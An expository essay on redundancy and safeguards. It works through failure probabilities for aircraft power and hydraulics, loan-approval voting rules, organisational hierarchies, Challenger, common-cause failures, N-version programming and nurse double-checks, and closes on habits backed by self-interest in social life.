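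The No. 2 generator tripped at a normal load, which doubled the load on No. 1 and caused it to trip too. In the formula, R2 must be the probability that the reserve works after the main source has failed. Here that probability was much lower than No. 1's record on ordinary flights suggested, because on those flights it carried only half the load. A running reserve can therefore have a latent failure too. In this case, everyone could see that No. 1 was working, but not that it could no longer carry the full load alone.

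There had been four warnings before the Sacramento flight. In January the No. 1 generator cut out three times while the aircraft was taxiing on one engine and that generator was supplying all the power, which was in effect a full-load test. Both generators then failed on an approach to Atlanta the day before the Sacramento flight. After at least three of these events, mechanics checked the aircraft and found nothing wrong. Once, they ran the engine with the No. 1 generator carrying the full load, and it worked. The NTSB thinks it likely that if the airline had contacted Airbus, mechanics would have found the stored fault code and replaced the No. 1 generator in time.

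The ground checks probably missed the fault because it appeared only under certain conditions. According to Airbus, worn drives have the most trouble when the engines are close to idle, as they often are in a descent, and when the load rises suddenly. Airbus has therefore changed the test. Mechanics now check that each generator can supply the aircraft alone, and they add loads and start the APU to see whether the generator can withstand a sudden increase in load. Airlines are to run the test every 3,000 flight hours or 36 months.

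The part can wear out during that long interval between tests, so the advice to pilots also matters. If one generator fails and they can't reset it, Airbus tells them to start the APU, which restores a second full-sized source before the other generator can fail. Even a successful reset may not last, because the worn part is still there.

These measures may reduce double failures, but such failures still happen. On 10 February 2026 an American Airlines A319 lost both generators at Charlotte, North Carolina, according to preliminary data in the French investigation bureau BEA's *Incident to the Airbus A319 registered N9010R operated by American Airlines*. The ram air turbine deployed, and the aircraft landed safely.

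## Choosing between the two forms: which error matters more

An aircraft has a disjunctive power supply because losing power is much worse than having a reserve start unnecessarily. Many decisions are less one-sided. A bank loses money when it lends to someone who defaults, but it also loses business when it rejects someone who would have repaid. If two loan officers can check each application, the bank must decide whether to require both approvals or just one.

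### The error rates

The output here is "the bank makes the loan". Suppose the officers judge independently, and each approves a bad application with probability a and refuses a good one with probability r.

If the loan needs both approvals, the design is conjunctive. The bank makes a bad loan only if both officers wrongly approve it, which has probability a². It makes a good loan only if neither officer wrongly refuses it, which has probability (1 − r)², so it turns away a good borrower with probability 1 − (1 − r)².

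If either officer's approval is enough, the design is disjunctive. The bank turns away a good borrower only if both officers do, which has probability r². It makes a bad loan if at least one officer approves it, which has probability 1 − (1 − a)².

With a third officer, the bank could also let two approvals out of three decide. It would then make a bad loan with probability

3a²(1 − a) + a³.

The first term covers the three ways exactly two officers can approve the loan, and a³ covers the case where all three do. The formula for refusing a good borrower is the same, with r in place of a.

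The table gives the results if a is 10% and r is 5%.

| Rule | Chance of making a bad loan | Chance of refusing a good one |
|---|---|---|
| One officer decides | a = 10% | r = 5% |
| Both of two must approve | a² = 1% | 1 − (1 − r)² = 9.75% |
| Either of two may approve | 1 − (1 − a)² = 19% | r² = 0.25% |
| Two of three must approve | 3a²(1 − a) + a³ = 2.8% | 3r²(1 − r) + r³ = 0.725% |

With two officers, the bank reduces one error and nearly doubles the other. It could make a similar trade with one officer by telling that officer to be stricter or more lenient. *Revisiting the Unitary Actor Assumption* (2026), a paper on how firms combine individual judgements, distinguishes a change in strictness from an improvement in accuracy, which makes both errors less likely. Voting can work like an improvement in accuracy. In the table, both errors are less likely under the two-out-of-three rule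 than with a single officer, as they will be whenever a and r are both below 50%.

Nuclear reactors commonly use this kind of voting for automatic shutdown. Suppose three sensors measure the pressure, and the reactor shuts down when any two give a dangerous reading. One sensor that reads too high can't cause a needless shutdown, and one that has stopped working can't prevent a necessary one.

### When to require both approvals

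The two designs differ only on applications that receive one approval and one refusal, which only the disjunctive design lets through. The bank can therefore choose between them by asking whether it would make or lose money on those applications.

A bad application gets a mixed review with probability 2a(1 − a), which is 18% in the example. For a good application the probability is 2r(1 − r), or 9.5%. Let b be the share of applications that are bad, L the cost of making a bad loan and G the cost of refusing a good one. Leaving out the 2 on each side, the conjunctive design is better if

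b × L × a(1 − a) > (1 − b) × G × r(1 − r).

With the example's error rates, a(1 − a) is 0.09 and r(1 − r) is 0.0475, so the condition becomes

bL / ((1 − b)G) > 0.53.

If the two errors cost the same, the bank should require both approvals when more than about 35% of applications are bad. If bad applications are rarer, each bad loan has to cost more to justify the extra refusals.

| Share of applications that are bad | Require both approvals if a bad loan costs more than |
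|---|---|
| 50% | 0.53 times as much as refusing a good one |
| 10% | 4.75 times |
| 1% | 52 times |
| 0.1% | 527 times |

Requiring a second approval may not be justified if the error it guards against is rare enough, even if that error is very damaging. When nearly all applications are good, people can also easily overlook how many good ones the second officer will refuse.

Suppose the bank receives 1,000 applications, of which 100 are bad. A bad loan costs the bank £10,000, and refusing a good one costs £1,000. To save time, the second officer reads an application only if the first officer's decision hasn't settled it. Under the two-out-of-three rule, the third officer reads it only if the first two disagree.

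| Rule | Bad loans made | Good loans refused | Cost of errors | Reviews needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One officer decides | 10 | 45 | £145,000 | 1,000 |
| Both of two must approve | 1 | 88 | £97,750 | 1,865 |
| Either of two may approve | 19 | 2 | £192,250 | 1,135 |
| Two of three must approve | 3 | 7 | £34,525 | 2,104 |

A bad loan costs ten times as much as a refusal, well above the ratio of 4.75 in the previous table, so requiring both approvals is better than accepting either. If both officers have the same error rates, the cost with one officer is exactly halfway between the costs of the two forms, whatever those rates are. Choosing the wrong form is therefore worse than not hiring a second officer.

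Requiring both approvals saves £47,250 compared with one officer but takes 865 more reviews, so it's worthwhile only if a review costs less than about £55. The two-out-of-three rule saves £110,475 for about 1,100 extra reviews, or about £100 per extra review. It needs only 13% more reviews than requiring both approvals, because the first two officers usually agree.

The two-out-of-three rule isn't always the best choice, though. It approves nearly three times as many bad loans as a rule that requires two approvals out of two. If 10% of applications are bad, errors cost less under the stricter rule when a bad loan costs more than about 45 times as much as refusing a good one.

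### Hierarchies and polyarchies

The economists Sah and Stiglitz used the idea of mixed reviews to compare ways of organising an economy in *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (1985; published in the *American Economic Review* in 1986). In what they call a hierarchy, a lower bureau examines each project and forwards the ones it approves to a higher bureau, which makes the final decision. In a polyarchy, a project goes to one of two firms, and if that firm rejects it, the other can still accept it. For the outcome "the project goes ahead", the hierarchy is conjunctive and the polyarchy is disjunctive. Sah and Stiglitz saw them as simplified versions of a bureaucratic economy and a market economy.

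They first assume that every bureau and firm has the same chance, p, of approving a given project, and that p is higher for more profitable projects. A hierarchy then accepts the project with probability p², and a polyarchy with probability 2p − p². The difference is 2p(1 − p), which is positive unless p is 0 or 1. A polyarchy therefore accepts more good projects and more bad ones, wherever one draws the line between good and bad.

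Which system earns more depends on the same condition as the bank's choice. If good and bad projects are equally common and the gains and losses are the same size, a polyarchy earns more when its checkers are more likely to reject a good project than to accept a bad one. A larger share of good projects also favours a polyarchy.

Real economies mix the two forms. As Sah and Stiglitz point out, a large firm often works like a hierarchy internally while competing with other firms in a polyarchy. They leave out several of the usual arguments about markets, including those about incentives and political freedom, so their model can show how an economy's structure combines errors of judgement but not which kind of economy is better overall.

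*Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (1988) extends the analysis to committees and weighs the benefit of more evaluations against their cost. It treats both the size of a committee and the number of approvals required as choices. In the loan example, requiring three approvals out of five would reduce bad loans to 0.86% and refusals of good borrowers to 0.12%. A bank might still prefer three officers, because the other two would prevent few additional errors.

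### Checkers adjust their standards

These results depend on error rates staying the same under every rule. Sah and Stiglitz then drop this assumption and let each checker choose how good a project must look before approving it.

The lower bureau in a hierarchy can be lenient because the higher bureau will check its approvals. A firm in a polyarchy knows that nobody will recheck what it approves, and that the other firm has already rejected some of the projects it receives. Under the model's assumptions, firms in a polyarchy therefore set stricter standards than bureaus in a hierarchy. With these standards, the polyarchy may not accept more projects than the hierarchy.

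With fixed error rates, a larger share of bad projects favours the hierarchy, but this result can reverse when error rates are not fixed. Sah and Stiglitz work through a case in which a good project gains as much as a bad one loses, and each checker's estimate of a project's value contains a random error that is equally likely to take any value within a fixed range. In this case, the polyarchy earns more when fewer than half the projects are good.

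When most projects are bad, checkers in both systems become strict. Suppose, as an extreme case, that they never approve a bad project but reject 30% of the good ones. A polyarchy can then give rejected projects a second chance without letting any bad ones through. It loses only 9% of the good projects, while a hierarchy loses 51%.

This reversal shows that a bank can't simply put the error rates of officers working alone into the formula for two. If officers become more lenient once they know a colleague will check their approvals, the rate of bad loans will be higher than a², so the bank should measure the error rates again after changing the rule. The reversal comes from a special case, however, and doesn't show that polyarchies are generally better at handling bad projects.

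### Checkers influence one another

Sah and Stiglitz assume that the higher bureau learns only that the lower one approved a project, and that it makes the best use of this information. But people often give other people's opinions too much weight. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that when people decide in sequence, early opinions can influence later ones too much and lock a group into the wrong choice.

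Suppose the second loan officer copies the first officer's decision half the time and otherwise judges independently. If both must approve, the chance of making a bad loan is

0.10 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.10) = 5.5%,

instead of 1%. The chance of refusing a good one falls from 9.75% to about 7.4%. If either may approve, the chance of making a bad loan falls from 19% to 14.5%, but the chance of refusing a good one rises from 0.25% to about 2.6%. In both designs, copying moves the error rates halfway back to those of a single officer.

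Copying halves the number of mixed reviews for good and bad applications alike, so the condition for choosing between the two forms stays the same. The bank should make the same choice, but it gets only half the benefit. The condition would change if the second officer copied approvals more readily for bad applications than for good ones, perhaps because dishonest applicants were more persuasive.

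The bank can reduce copying by having both officers record a decision before either sees the other's. This takes more time, since both must read every application. Berger and colleagues propose an arrangement that takes less staff time, in which a person and an AI system decide independently and a second person breaks the tie if they disagree. It is a two-out-of-three rule that uses fewer people, and at least one person always agrees with the final decision. The designers can also adjust the AI system to favour one error over the other, which is harder to do with people.

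Berger and colleagues tested the arrangement on six sets of human and machine judgements, covering skin cancer, deepfake videos, geopolitical forecasts and predictions of whether offenders would be rearrested. Compared with a majority vote of three people, it improved accuracy by up to 10 percentage points and reduced the cost of decisions by 28% to 44%. But the test combined judgements that people had already made for other studies, so it can't show whether a tie-breaker would judge differently after learning that the first two had disagreed.

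Checkers can also make errors together without copying each other, for instance when they rely on the same misleading information. In *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, Li and Hai (2026) tested how much the choice of voting rule matters when checkers share errors in this way. They collected 174,384 votes from 28 language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots. The models approved or rejected factual claims, solutions to maths problems, computer programs and answers to questions, and the researchers knew the correct decision in every case.

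Li and Hai used half the cases to estimate each model's error rates and choose how many approvals a committee should require. They used the other half to measure the cost of the committee's errors. They repeated this with values of bL / ((1 − b)G), the ratio in the bank's condition, from 0.25 to 4.

Choosing the number of approvals based on the cost of each kind of error, while treating the models' errors as independent, reduced the average cost by about 13% compared with a simple majority. Accounting for shared errors reduced it by about another 3 percentage points. So most of the improvement came from considering which error cost more, even though the errors weren't independent. Most organisations don't have hundreds of past cases where they know the right decision, so they can't estimate their checkers' error rates as well, and the result may not carry over to them.

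### Heimann and the Challenger launch

At every launch, NASA can err by launching an unsafe vehicle or by delaying a safe one. In *Understanding the Challenger Disaster*, the political scientist Heimann (1993) applied a theory of both errors to the agency's organisation before and after the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in January 1986. He built on Martin Landau's work on redundancy in public administration.

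Heimann's theory compares serial structures, in which every unit must approve, with parallel structures, in which approval from any one unit is enough. For the output "the shuttle launches", the serial structure is conjunctive and the parallel structure is disjunctive.

Suppose one planned launch in 100 were unsafe and NASA's reviewers had the same error rates as the loan officers. Requiring both reviewers to approve a launch would then be better than letting either one approve it alone, as long as losing a shuttle was worse than 52 needless delays. Challenger's loss killed seven people and destroyed one of NASA's four operational shuttles, so it's hard to believe that 52 short delays would have been worse.

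Challenger broke apart soon after taking off on an unusually cold morning. In *The Challenger tragedy was caused by an Apollo mistake, terminating risk analysis*, Jones identifies the immediate cause as the decision to launch in weather that impaired the O-rings, the rubber seals in the booster rockets. Allan McDonald, an engineer at the booster manufacturer Morton Thiokol, had refused to sign the launch approval. According to Vice's *How Mistakes Were Made*, his boss, Joe Kilminster, signed it instead. The official inquiry found that McDonald had been told his concerns would be passed on "in advisory capacity".

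The launch needed the company's approval, as in a conjunctive design, but the company's own check was disjunctive because another person there could sign if the first refused. With the loan officers' error rates, this would raise the chance of approving an unsafe launch from 10% to 19%, even if the second person judged independently. An organisation can let a deputy sign for someone who is ill without weakening the check in this way, but the deputy shouldn't be able to overrule someone who has already refused.

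More signatures might not have prevented the accident. Engineers and managers had seen damage to the seals on earlier flights and had come to accept it, so more reviewers might have made the same mistake. Jones also argues that NASA's managers had stopped analysing risk years earlier because the estimates for the Apollo Moon programme were so alarming. Without such estimates, they had little basis for judging how many launches were likely to be unsafe, which they needed to know to choose a sensible approval rule.

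Some errors are also harder to observe than others. In a later book, Heimann tested his theory on NASA and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether medicines can be sold in the United States. Doctors may eventually notice the injuries if the FDA approves a harmful drug, but nobody can easily identify the patients who would have been helped by a useful drug it rejected. A regulator that learns only from visible mistakes will therefore tend to become too strict.

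At NASA, the visibility of the errors can instead favour fewer checks. Delays are frequent and obvious, while an unsafe launch may end without an accident and look like a success. *Repeated Failures in the Management of High Risk Technologies* (Heimann, 2005) examines "cycles of failure" in organisations that manage dangerous technologies. One plausible cycle begins when managers add approvals after an accident. If the approvals help to prevent another accident for years, managers may come to see the delays as unnecessary and remove approvals or let people bypass them.

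## When both mechanisms fail together

A second mechanism, such as an extra approval before a launch or a reserve circuit in an aircraft, is useful only if it works when the first one fails. If two mechanisms each fail on one occasion in 1,000, and their failures are independent, the chance that both fail together is one in a million. Common-cause failures, in which a single cause disables both mechanisms, can account for nearly all the risk of losing both, even when they are a small share of all failures.

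### The beta-factor model

Engineers can allow for common causes with the beta-factor model, which divides a mechanism's failures into those it suffers alone and those it shares with the other mechanism. Let p be the probability that each mechanism fails, and let β (the Greek letter beta) be the shared fraction of those failures. A shared failure then has probability βp, and two separate failures on the same occasion have probability ((1 − β)p)². Adding them gives

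probability that both fail ≈ βp + ((1 − β)p)².

If p is 0.001 and β is 5%, this is

0.00005 + 0.0000009 ≈ 0.00005,

or about 5 in 100,000. That is some fifty times the one in a million that independence implies, and shared failures make up 98% of it. Once the first mechanism has failed, the chance that the second has failed too is about 5%, not 0.1%.

The table gives the expected number of joint failures in 100 million occasions.

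| Arrangement | Independent failures | 5% shared failures |
|---|---|---|
| Two mechanisms, each failing once in 1,000 | 100 | 5,090 |
| Three mechanisms, each failing once in 1,000 | 0.1 | 5,000 |
| Two mechanisms, each failing once in 10,000 | 1 | 501 |

A third mechanism barely helps because, under the model's assumptions, a shared cause would disable it too. Making both mechanisms ten times as reliable reduces joint failures tenfold rather than a hundredfold. Reducing β from 5% to 1%, without making either mechanism more reliable, would lower the first figure from 5,090 to about 1,100.

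The same calculation works for a conjunctive design if p is the probability that a mechanism lets the output through by mistake. In both cases, β is hard to estimate because most records contain very few joint failures. The 5% used here is only an illustration.

### Three hydraulic systems in one tail

On 19 July 1989 the tail engine of a United Airlines DC-10 burst at cruise with 296 people on board. According to the NTSB's *United Airlines Flight 232 McDonnell Douglas DC-10-10*, parts of the engine's fan broke away with enough force to disable all three hydraulic systems that powered the flight controls. The crew steered as well as they could by varying the thrust of the two wing engines, but the aircraft crashed as they tried to land at Sioux City, Iowa, and 111 people died.

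The designers had tried to keep the aircraft's three hydraulic systems independent. Each had its own pumps and fluid reservoirs, and the pumps drew on power sources of different designs, as Downer describes. These precautions protected the aircraft against three separate breakdowns on one flight. But all three systems ran through the tail, according to the FAA's *McDonnell Douglas D-10*, so debris from one engine could reach them all.

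*Fear of Flying*, published in the Los Angeles Times just after the crash, quotes the director of a private safety institute as saying that design engineers expected a triple hydraulic failure about once every 300 years. A second Los Angeles Times report (1989) suggests that estimate was optimistic. FAA officials told the paper that the crash was the third accident in which major damage in flight had caused, or nearly caused, a total loss of control. In 1985 a Japan Air Lines Boeing 747 had lost all four of its hydraulic systems after a rear bulkhead ruptured and the escaping air broke off part of the tail.

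After the Sioux City crash, every DC-10 received hydraulic fuses in the tail section of its third hydraulic system. These valves close when fluid rushes out of a broken line, so if debris cuts every line near the tail engine, enough of that system should survive for the crew to control the aircraft.

### Four engines in one cloud

Placing the mechanisms far apart doesn't help if the cause of failure is large enough to reach both. On 24 June 1982, a British Airways 747 was flying at 37,000 feet over the Indian Ocean when one engine stopped, followed within minutes by the other three. Volcanic ash had clogged them all. The crew glided down, 180 nautical miles from a usable runway, until the aircraft left the ash cloud and the engines restarted. The crew landed safely in Jakarta.

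A 747 can fly on one engine, so designers had regarded the loss of all four as practically impossible. If each engine failed independently on one flight in 10,000, all four would fail on one flight in 10 million billion. According to Downer, the industry was so confident that it taught pilots to treat signs of a quadruple failure as an instrument fault.

The ash didn't make one engine damage another. It made failure more likely for every engine at the same time, which is enough to spoil the multiplication. Suppose that on 999 flights in 1,000, conditions are ordinary and each of two engines fails with probability 0.0005. On the remaining flight, conditions are harsh and each fails with probability 0.5. Each engine's average failure rate is then about 0.001. Even if the engines fail independently under any given conditions, the probability of losing both is about

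0.001 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.00025,

or 250 in a million instead of one. In general, the chance of a joint failure is the square of the average failure rate plus the variance of that rate across conditions. An engine's average record doesn't contain the variance, so nobody can calculate the joint risk from that record alone.

### One analysis for every battery

The Boeing 787 has a main battery and an auxiliary one, both lithium-ion. Engineers had studied how these batteries might fail, particularly what could cause thermal runaway, in which a battery's own heat makes it hotter still. *Resilience is an Emergent System Property* (Ladkin and Sieker, 2016) reports that Boeing's analysis identified overcharging as the only event that would lead to a fire. The battery's manufacturer, GS Yuasa, concluded that a short circuit inside a battery would produce only smoke.

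In November 2006 a battery being tested went into thermal runaway and burnt down a building. As Ladkin and Sieker understand it, nobody revised the analysis afterwards. In 2013 batteries ignited twice on 787s in airline service. The probable cause of one of these fires was a short circuit inside one cell of an auxiliary battery, which set off thermal runaway in the neighbouring cells.

These were separate events, not one aircraft losing both batteries at once. But the mistaken assumption applied to every battery of that design. A second safeguard against overcharging would not have protected against an internal short circuit, and a second battery of the same type would have had the same weakness.

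### Twenty-seven programs, one problem

A backup computer that runs the same software as the main one has the same software faults, so one fault can shut down both. In June 1996 the European rocket Ariane 5 veered off course 39 seconds into its first flight after its guidance computer and an identical backup shut down within milliseconds of each other. The software on both had produced a number too large for the system to handle.

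N-version programming is an attempt to keep mechanisms from failing together. Several programmers or teams separately write programs to the same specification, and the system uses the majority answer. The predicted benefit depends on the programs failing independently. Knight and Leveson (1986) tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*.

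Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California at Irvine wrote 27 programs for a simple anti-missile system, which had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. Knight and Leveson told them not to discuss the work with each other and accepted a program only after it passed 200 random tests. They then ran all the programs on a million more tests. For each test, they compared 241 results from every program with those of a reference program that had already passed several million tests.

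The programs were very reliable. Six of the 27 never failed, and 23 passed more than 99.9% of the tests. If their failures had been independent, two or more programs would be expected to fail together on about 127 tests, given their individual failure rates. They failed together on 1,255, including two tests on which eight programs failed.

One pair of programs shows how little a second program can add. One of the Virginia programs failed 323 tests, and one of the California programs failed all of the same tests. If their failures had been independent, the two programs would probably never have failed the same test.

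The students had made the same mistakes without consulting each other. Four compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which makes no difference in exact arithmetic but does at the limited precision the programs used. At least two overlooked one of the two ways three points can form a straight line. About half of the faults appeared in two or more programs.

Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of any problem are harder than others. The programmers named similar parts as the most difficult. A hard test then has the same effect as the ash cloud, because it makes every program more likely to fail. Ordinary testing may also catch one person's odd slips more easily than common misconceptions. Testing would then make each program more reliable, but a larger share of its remaining failures would also occur in the other programs.

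The experiment covered one problem and fairly short programs, and most of the programmers had little professional experience. Inexperience probably doesn't fully explain the shared faults, though, since the program by the most experienced real-time programmer also contained several of them. Knight and Leveson claimed to have refuted only the assumption of independence, not the usefulness of N-version programming.

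Their counts support that distinction. On average, a single program failed about 700 tests in a million. In a group of three chosen at random from the 27, at least two programs failed the same test about 37 times in a million on average. Voting therefore made failures about 19 times rarer, but if the programs had failed independently, there would have been only about one failure in a million.

### Two nurses and one dose

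Many hospitals require a second nurse to check a medicine before a patient receives it. This design is conjunctive for the output "the patient receives the dose", because both nurses must approve. It is meant to prevent wrongful action, such as giving a child ten times the right amount.

In 2016 researchers watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses on nine wards of a children's hospital in Sydney. For most medicines, the hospital's policy required two nurses to check each dose independently, without telling each other what they expected to find. Of the 3,563 doses that needed a double check, only 36 received an independent one. For another 3,296, one nurse told the other some of the information the second nurse was supposed to verify, such as the name of the drug. The remaining 231 had an incomplete check or none.

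The researchers excluded timing errors but counted any other departure from the prescription, the manufacturer's instructions or hospital policy as an error. They found 72 errors per 100 doses with a double check and 71 per 100 without. After they adjusted for differences between patients, nurses and circumstances, the odds of an error were 11% lower with a double check, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 35% lower to 21% higher. The study therefore provides no good evidence of a benefit, though it doesn't rule one out. It also can't show whether independent checks work, because the nurses made so few of them. Each double check took 6.4 minutes on average, and the checks cost the hospital an estimated 2.7 million Australian dollars a year.

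When the policy left the decision to the nurses, the doses they chose to double-check had 29 errors per 100, compared with 37 per 100 for the doses they didn't. Nurses may have asked for help when they were unsure, and a colleague may pay more attention to a real question than to a routine request. But because the nurses chose which doses to check, other differences between the two groups could explain the result.

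A randomised trial, *Is independent double checking superior to single checking* (2026), tested independent checks directly. In simulated drug rounds, 82 nurses looked for errors that the researchers had planted. Nurses checking alone caught 66.3% of them, and pairs checking independently caught 77.7%. If a second nurse had caught the same share of the errors that the first one missed, the pairs would have caught

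1 − (1 − 0.663)² ≈ 89%.

They missed about twice as many errors as that calculation predicts. Some errors were probably harder for everyone to spot, but the nurses also seem to have relied on each other. Those with less than five years' experience detected 26% more errors when checking alone than when they checked first and knew that a colleague would check after them. The second check did not significantly improve detection for these nurses, but it raised detection from 63.2% to 82.5% among experienced nurses.

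### When the second mechanism adds danger

A second nurse who notices nothing takes up time but does no direct harm. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that extra safeguards can also cause accidents. Each spare part, and each sensor or switch that manages it, can interact with the rest of a system in ways its designers didn't foresee. The Space Shuttle had thousands of single points of failure, but Perrow thought its extensive redundancy elsewhere made its behaviour mysterious even to its designers.

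Ladkin and Sieker apply his idea to the blackout that hit parts of the United States and Canada on 14 August 2003. An electricity grid usually has several routes to the same customers, but when one line shuts down, the others have to carry its load. That afternoon a protective relay shut down a major line in Ohio that had no fault but was carrying 130% of its nominal capacity. The relay worked as its designers intended, but it couldn't distinguish a heavy load from a fault. Under those conditions, its action was enough to bring down the system. It caused many other lines to shut down, and the blackout followed within about seven minutes.

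Downer shows with an invented example how adding spares can increase risk. An aircraft can fly on one engine, but each engine has a one-in-ten chance of failing during a flight, and one failure in ten is an explosion that destroys the aircraft. With n engines, the probability of a catastrophe is

1 − (0.99ⁿ − 0.09ⁿ).

Here 0.99ⁿ is the probability that no engine explodes. From it we subtract 0.09ⁿ, the probability that every engine fails without exploding.

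| Engines | All engines fail | At least one explodes | Catastrophe of either kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1.0% | 10.0% |
| 2 | 1% | 2.0% | 2.8% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 3.9% | 3.9% |

The second engine is well worth having, but the third and fourth increase the risk of an explosion by more than they reduce the risk of losing all power. The numbers are unrealistic, and if explosions were less likely, more engines would be better. But Boeing has used the same reasoning, with very different probabilities, to argue that its 777 is safer with two engines than with more.

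The political scientist Scott Sagan applied similar doubts to organisations. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), as Downer summarises it, Sagan found that false indications from safety devices and backup systems in the American missile-warning network had nearly triggered nuclear war. In a 2004 article, Sagan argued that adding guards at nuclear sites could make them less secure. Each extra guard is another insider who could help a thief, and guards may make less effort if they believe the others will compensate.

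Sagan also warned of overcompensation, in which people who feel protected take more risks. Downer thinks this may have contributed to the Challenger launch. Each booster joint had a second O-ring behind the first, no failure had ever breached both, and the spare made NASA more confident. But both rings were in the same cold joint. Overcompensation cancels the whole benefit of a second mechanism only if people add as much risk as the mechanism removes. Whether they do has to be measured in each case and can't be inferred from an accident like Challenger.

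### Why independence is hard to prove

An engineer who wants to multiply two failure rates needs evidence that the failures are independent. The most direct test is to run both mechanisms together and count how often they fail at the same time. But to show with 95% confidence that they fail together no more than once in a million trials, the engineer would need about three million trials with no joint failures. At the one-in-a-billion level that aircraft regulators expect, testing for joint failures is as impractical as testing a single part, so engineers can't use it to justify multiplying the rates in place of testing.

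Butler and Finelli reached a similar conclusion about separately written programs in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*. They argued that no experiment can show that such programs fail independently at the reliability life-critical software needs, and that the other arguments for independence are too weak to justify assuming it.

An engineer could drop the assumption and use a cautious value of β instead, but this makes the target much harder to meet. If failures are independent, two mechanisms meet a target of one joint failure in a billion hours when each fails about once in 32,000 hours, a rate that testing can demonstrate. If 5% of failures are shared, each mechanism must fail no more than about once in 50 million hours, which is too rare for testing to demonstrate.

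Designing the two mechanisms differently should reduce β, but Downer points out that nobody can make them different in every respect. Two circuits might have different wires but the same voltage, the same mechanics and the same damp air around them. Someone has to decide which differences matter, and experts may disagree. When Boeing sought approval for the 747-400, American and European regulators had identically worded rules on separating redundant wiring but interpreted them differently. Boeing had to redesign the wiring to satisfy the Europeans, and the aircraft now exists in two versions.

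Different designs may also share an assumption about what conditions are normal. If engineers build every engine to withstand birds of up to 4 pounds, a 20-pound swan will strain all of them, even if their designs differ.

### Separation, diversity and testing

Despite these doubts, Downer considers redundancy indispensable. A second mechanism can help even if it isn't perfectly independent of the first, and designers can often find and remove a shared cause of failure.

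When two mechanisms share a location, the obvious remedy is to move them apart. The FAA requires manufacturers to space engines apart on the wing and enclose them in casings that can contain broken fan blades. Fragments can still escape, as they did from the Qantas A380's engine, but that aircraft lost only one hydraulic circuit.

Two mechanisms can also fail together because the same people maintain both. On one Lockheed L-1011, the same maintenance staff worked on all three engines and left out the rings that stop oil from leaking, and more than one engine failed in flight. Airlines that want to fly twin-engined aircraft across wide oceans must now have different people do the same maintenance job on each engine. This keeps one person's slip from disabling both engines, although the two mechanics could still follow the same faulty manual.

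Another remedy is functional diversity, in which the mechanisms use different kinds of information. An aircraft can measure its altitude by air pressure, radar and satellite signals. A blocked pressure sensor does not affect the radar, although a violent enough storm might affect both.

Diverse mechanisms can also be useful without a vote. Knight and Leveson describe a Swedish railway system around Gothenburg in which two separately written programs controlled the signals, and the lights turned red if the programs' results differed. This design is conjunctive for the output "the signal turns green", so it fails dangerously only if both programs make the same unsafe error at the same time. It works well for trains because stopping them is usually safe. An aircraft can't stop in flight, but the flap controls of the Airbus A310 disconnected when two programs disagreed, and the crew could land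 safely without them.

Because of the cost, only a few critical systems used to run several separately written versions of a program. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that cheap AI-written code has led people to experiment with the method again, although AI models can also make the same errors as each other.

Testing can at least reveal common causes. Knight and Leveson note that hardware designers plan for diversity by searching systematically for ways one cause could make several parts fail, then changing the design. The battery fire that burnt down a building in 2006 could have revealed such a cause if engineers had treated it as evidence against their analysis.

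The safety record of airliners is the best evidence for the defenders of redundancy. Downer accepts that aircraft generally turn out to be as safe as regulators predict, but he attributes the accuracy of the predictions mainly to experience, because regulators require new aircraft to resemble earlier ones whose performance they know. Redundancy may still have made those earlier aircraft safe. But if he is right, the record isn't good evidence that redundancy will make a new technology safe, because the accidents that would reveal its shared causes of failure haven't happened yet.

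### Different parts or more copies

A reserve that differs from the main mechanism can be better than a copy even if it is less reliable. Suppose the main mechanism fails once in 1,000 uses. A copy of it shares 5% of its failures, so both fail about 5 times in 100,000. A different kind of reserve fails ten times as often, once in 100 uses, but shares only 1% of the main mechanism's failures. The probability that both fail is then

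0.001 × (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.01) ≈ 0.00002,

or 2 in 100,000. The less reliable reserve gives more than twice the protection, because it is more likely to be working when someone needs it.

Biologists call this kind of overlap degeneracy. In *Pervasive Flexibility in Living Technologies through Degeneracy Based Design*, the term means that different parts can do the same job in some circumstances but have different abilities in others. For example, cells can break down glucose through two chemical pathways, which can replace each other when necessary but differ in their other effects. Because the pathways work differently, a threat that blocks one may leave the other intact, even if the threat is new to the cell. Designing only for known threats doesn't provide this protection against new ones.

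Parts with several uses also don't have to sit idle. An army with two types of vehicle can use each for the work it does best and still send one in place of the other. This is less wasteful than keeping a spare, and regular use should reveal some faults that would stay hidden in an idle one. But a vehicle can't do two jobs at once, so it isn't a reliable reserve if both jobs are likely to become urgent together.

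Diversity also has drawbacks. Two designs need two sets of spare parts and two kinds of training, and each gains less experience in service than a single design would. Designers also tend not to make everything different. Van Rensselar points out that an aircraft's separate hydraulic circuits generally use the same type of fluid, so a problem with the fluid can affect them all. Copies are still sensible where most failures are local and random, such as a wire chafing through in one place. A second wire of the same type, routed through another part of the aircraft, will usually still carry the current.

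## Habits backed by self-interest: resilience in social life

Someone who returns phone calls out of politeness may never think about what they gain by it. If they stopped, they might lose friends or customers, and those losses could be enough to make them start again. Self-interest would then be a reserve mechanism, different in kind from the habit it supports. Pettit argues that many customs have such a reserve, which makes them resilient even if it has never been needed.

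### Explanations without a mechanism

The idea began as an answer to a problem about explanation in the social sciences. Biologists often explain a trait by what it does, such as saying that animals have hearts because hearts circulate blood. Natural selection makes this a real explanation, because ancestors with better hearts left more offspring, who inherited those hearts.

Sociologists and anthropologists have explained customs in a similar way. Émile Durkheim held that societies have religious rituals because the rituals promote solidarity, and A. R. Radcliffe-Brown explained peacemaking ceremonies by how they change the feelings of hostile groups. But usefulness alone can't create a ritual or sustain it. Nobody supposes that people designed these customs for their effects, and there is usually no evidence that anything like natural selection favoured them. Pettit calls this the problem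 of the empty black box, because the explanation needs a mechanism and nobody can find one.

Business firms are an exception. Some economists explain firms' decision-making procedures by their effect on profits. Competition is the mechanism, because firms with less profitable procedures are more likely to close.

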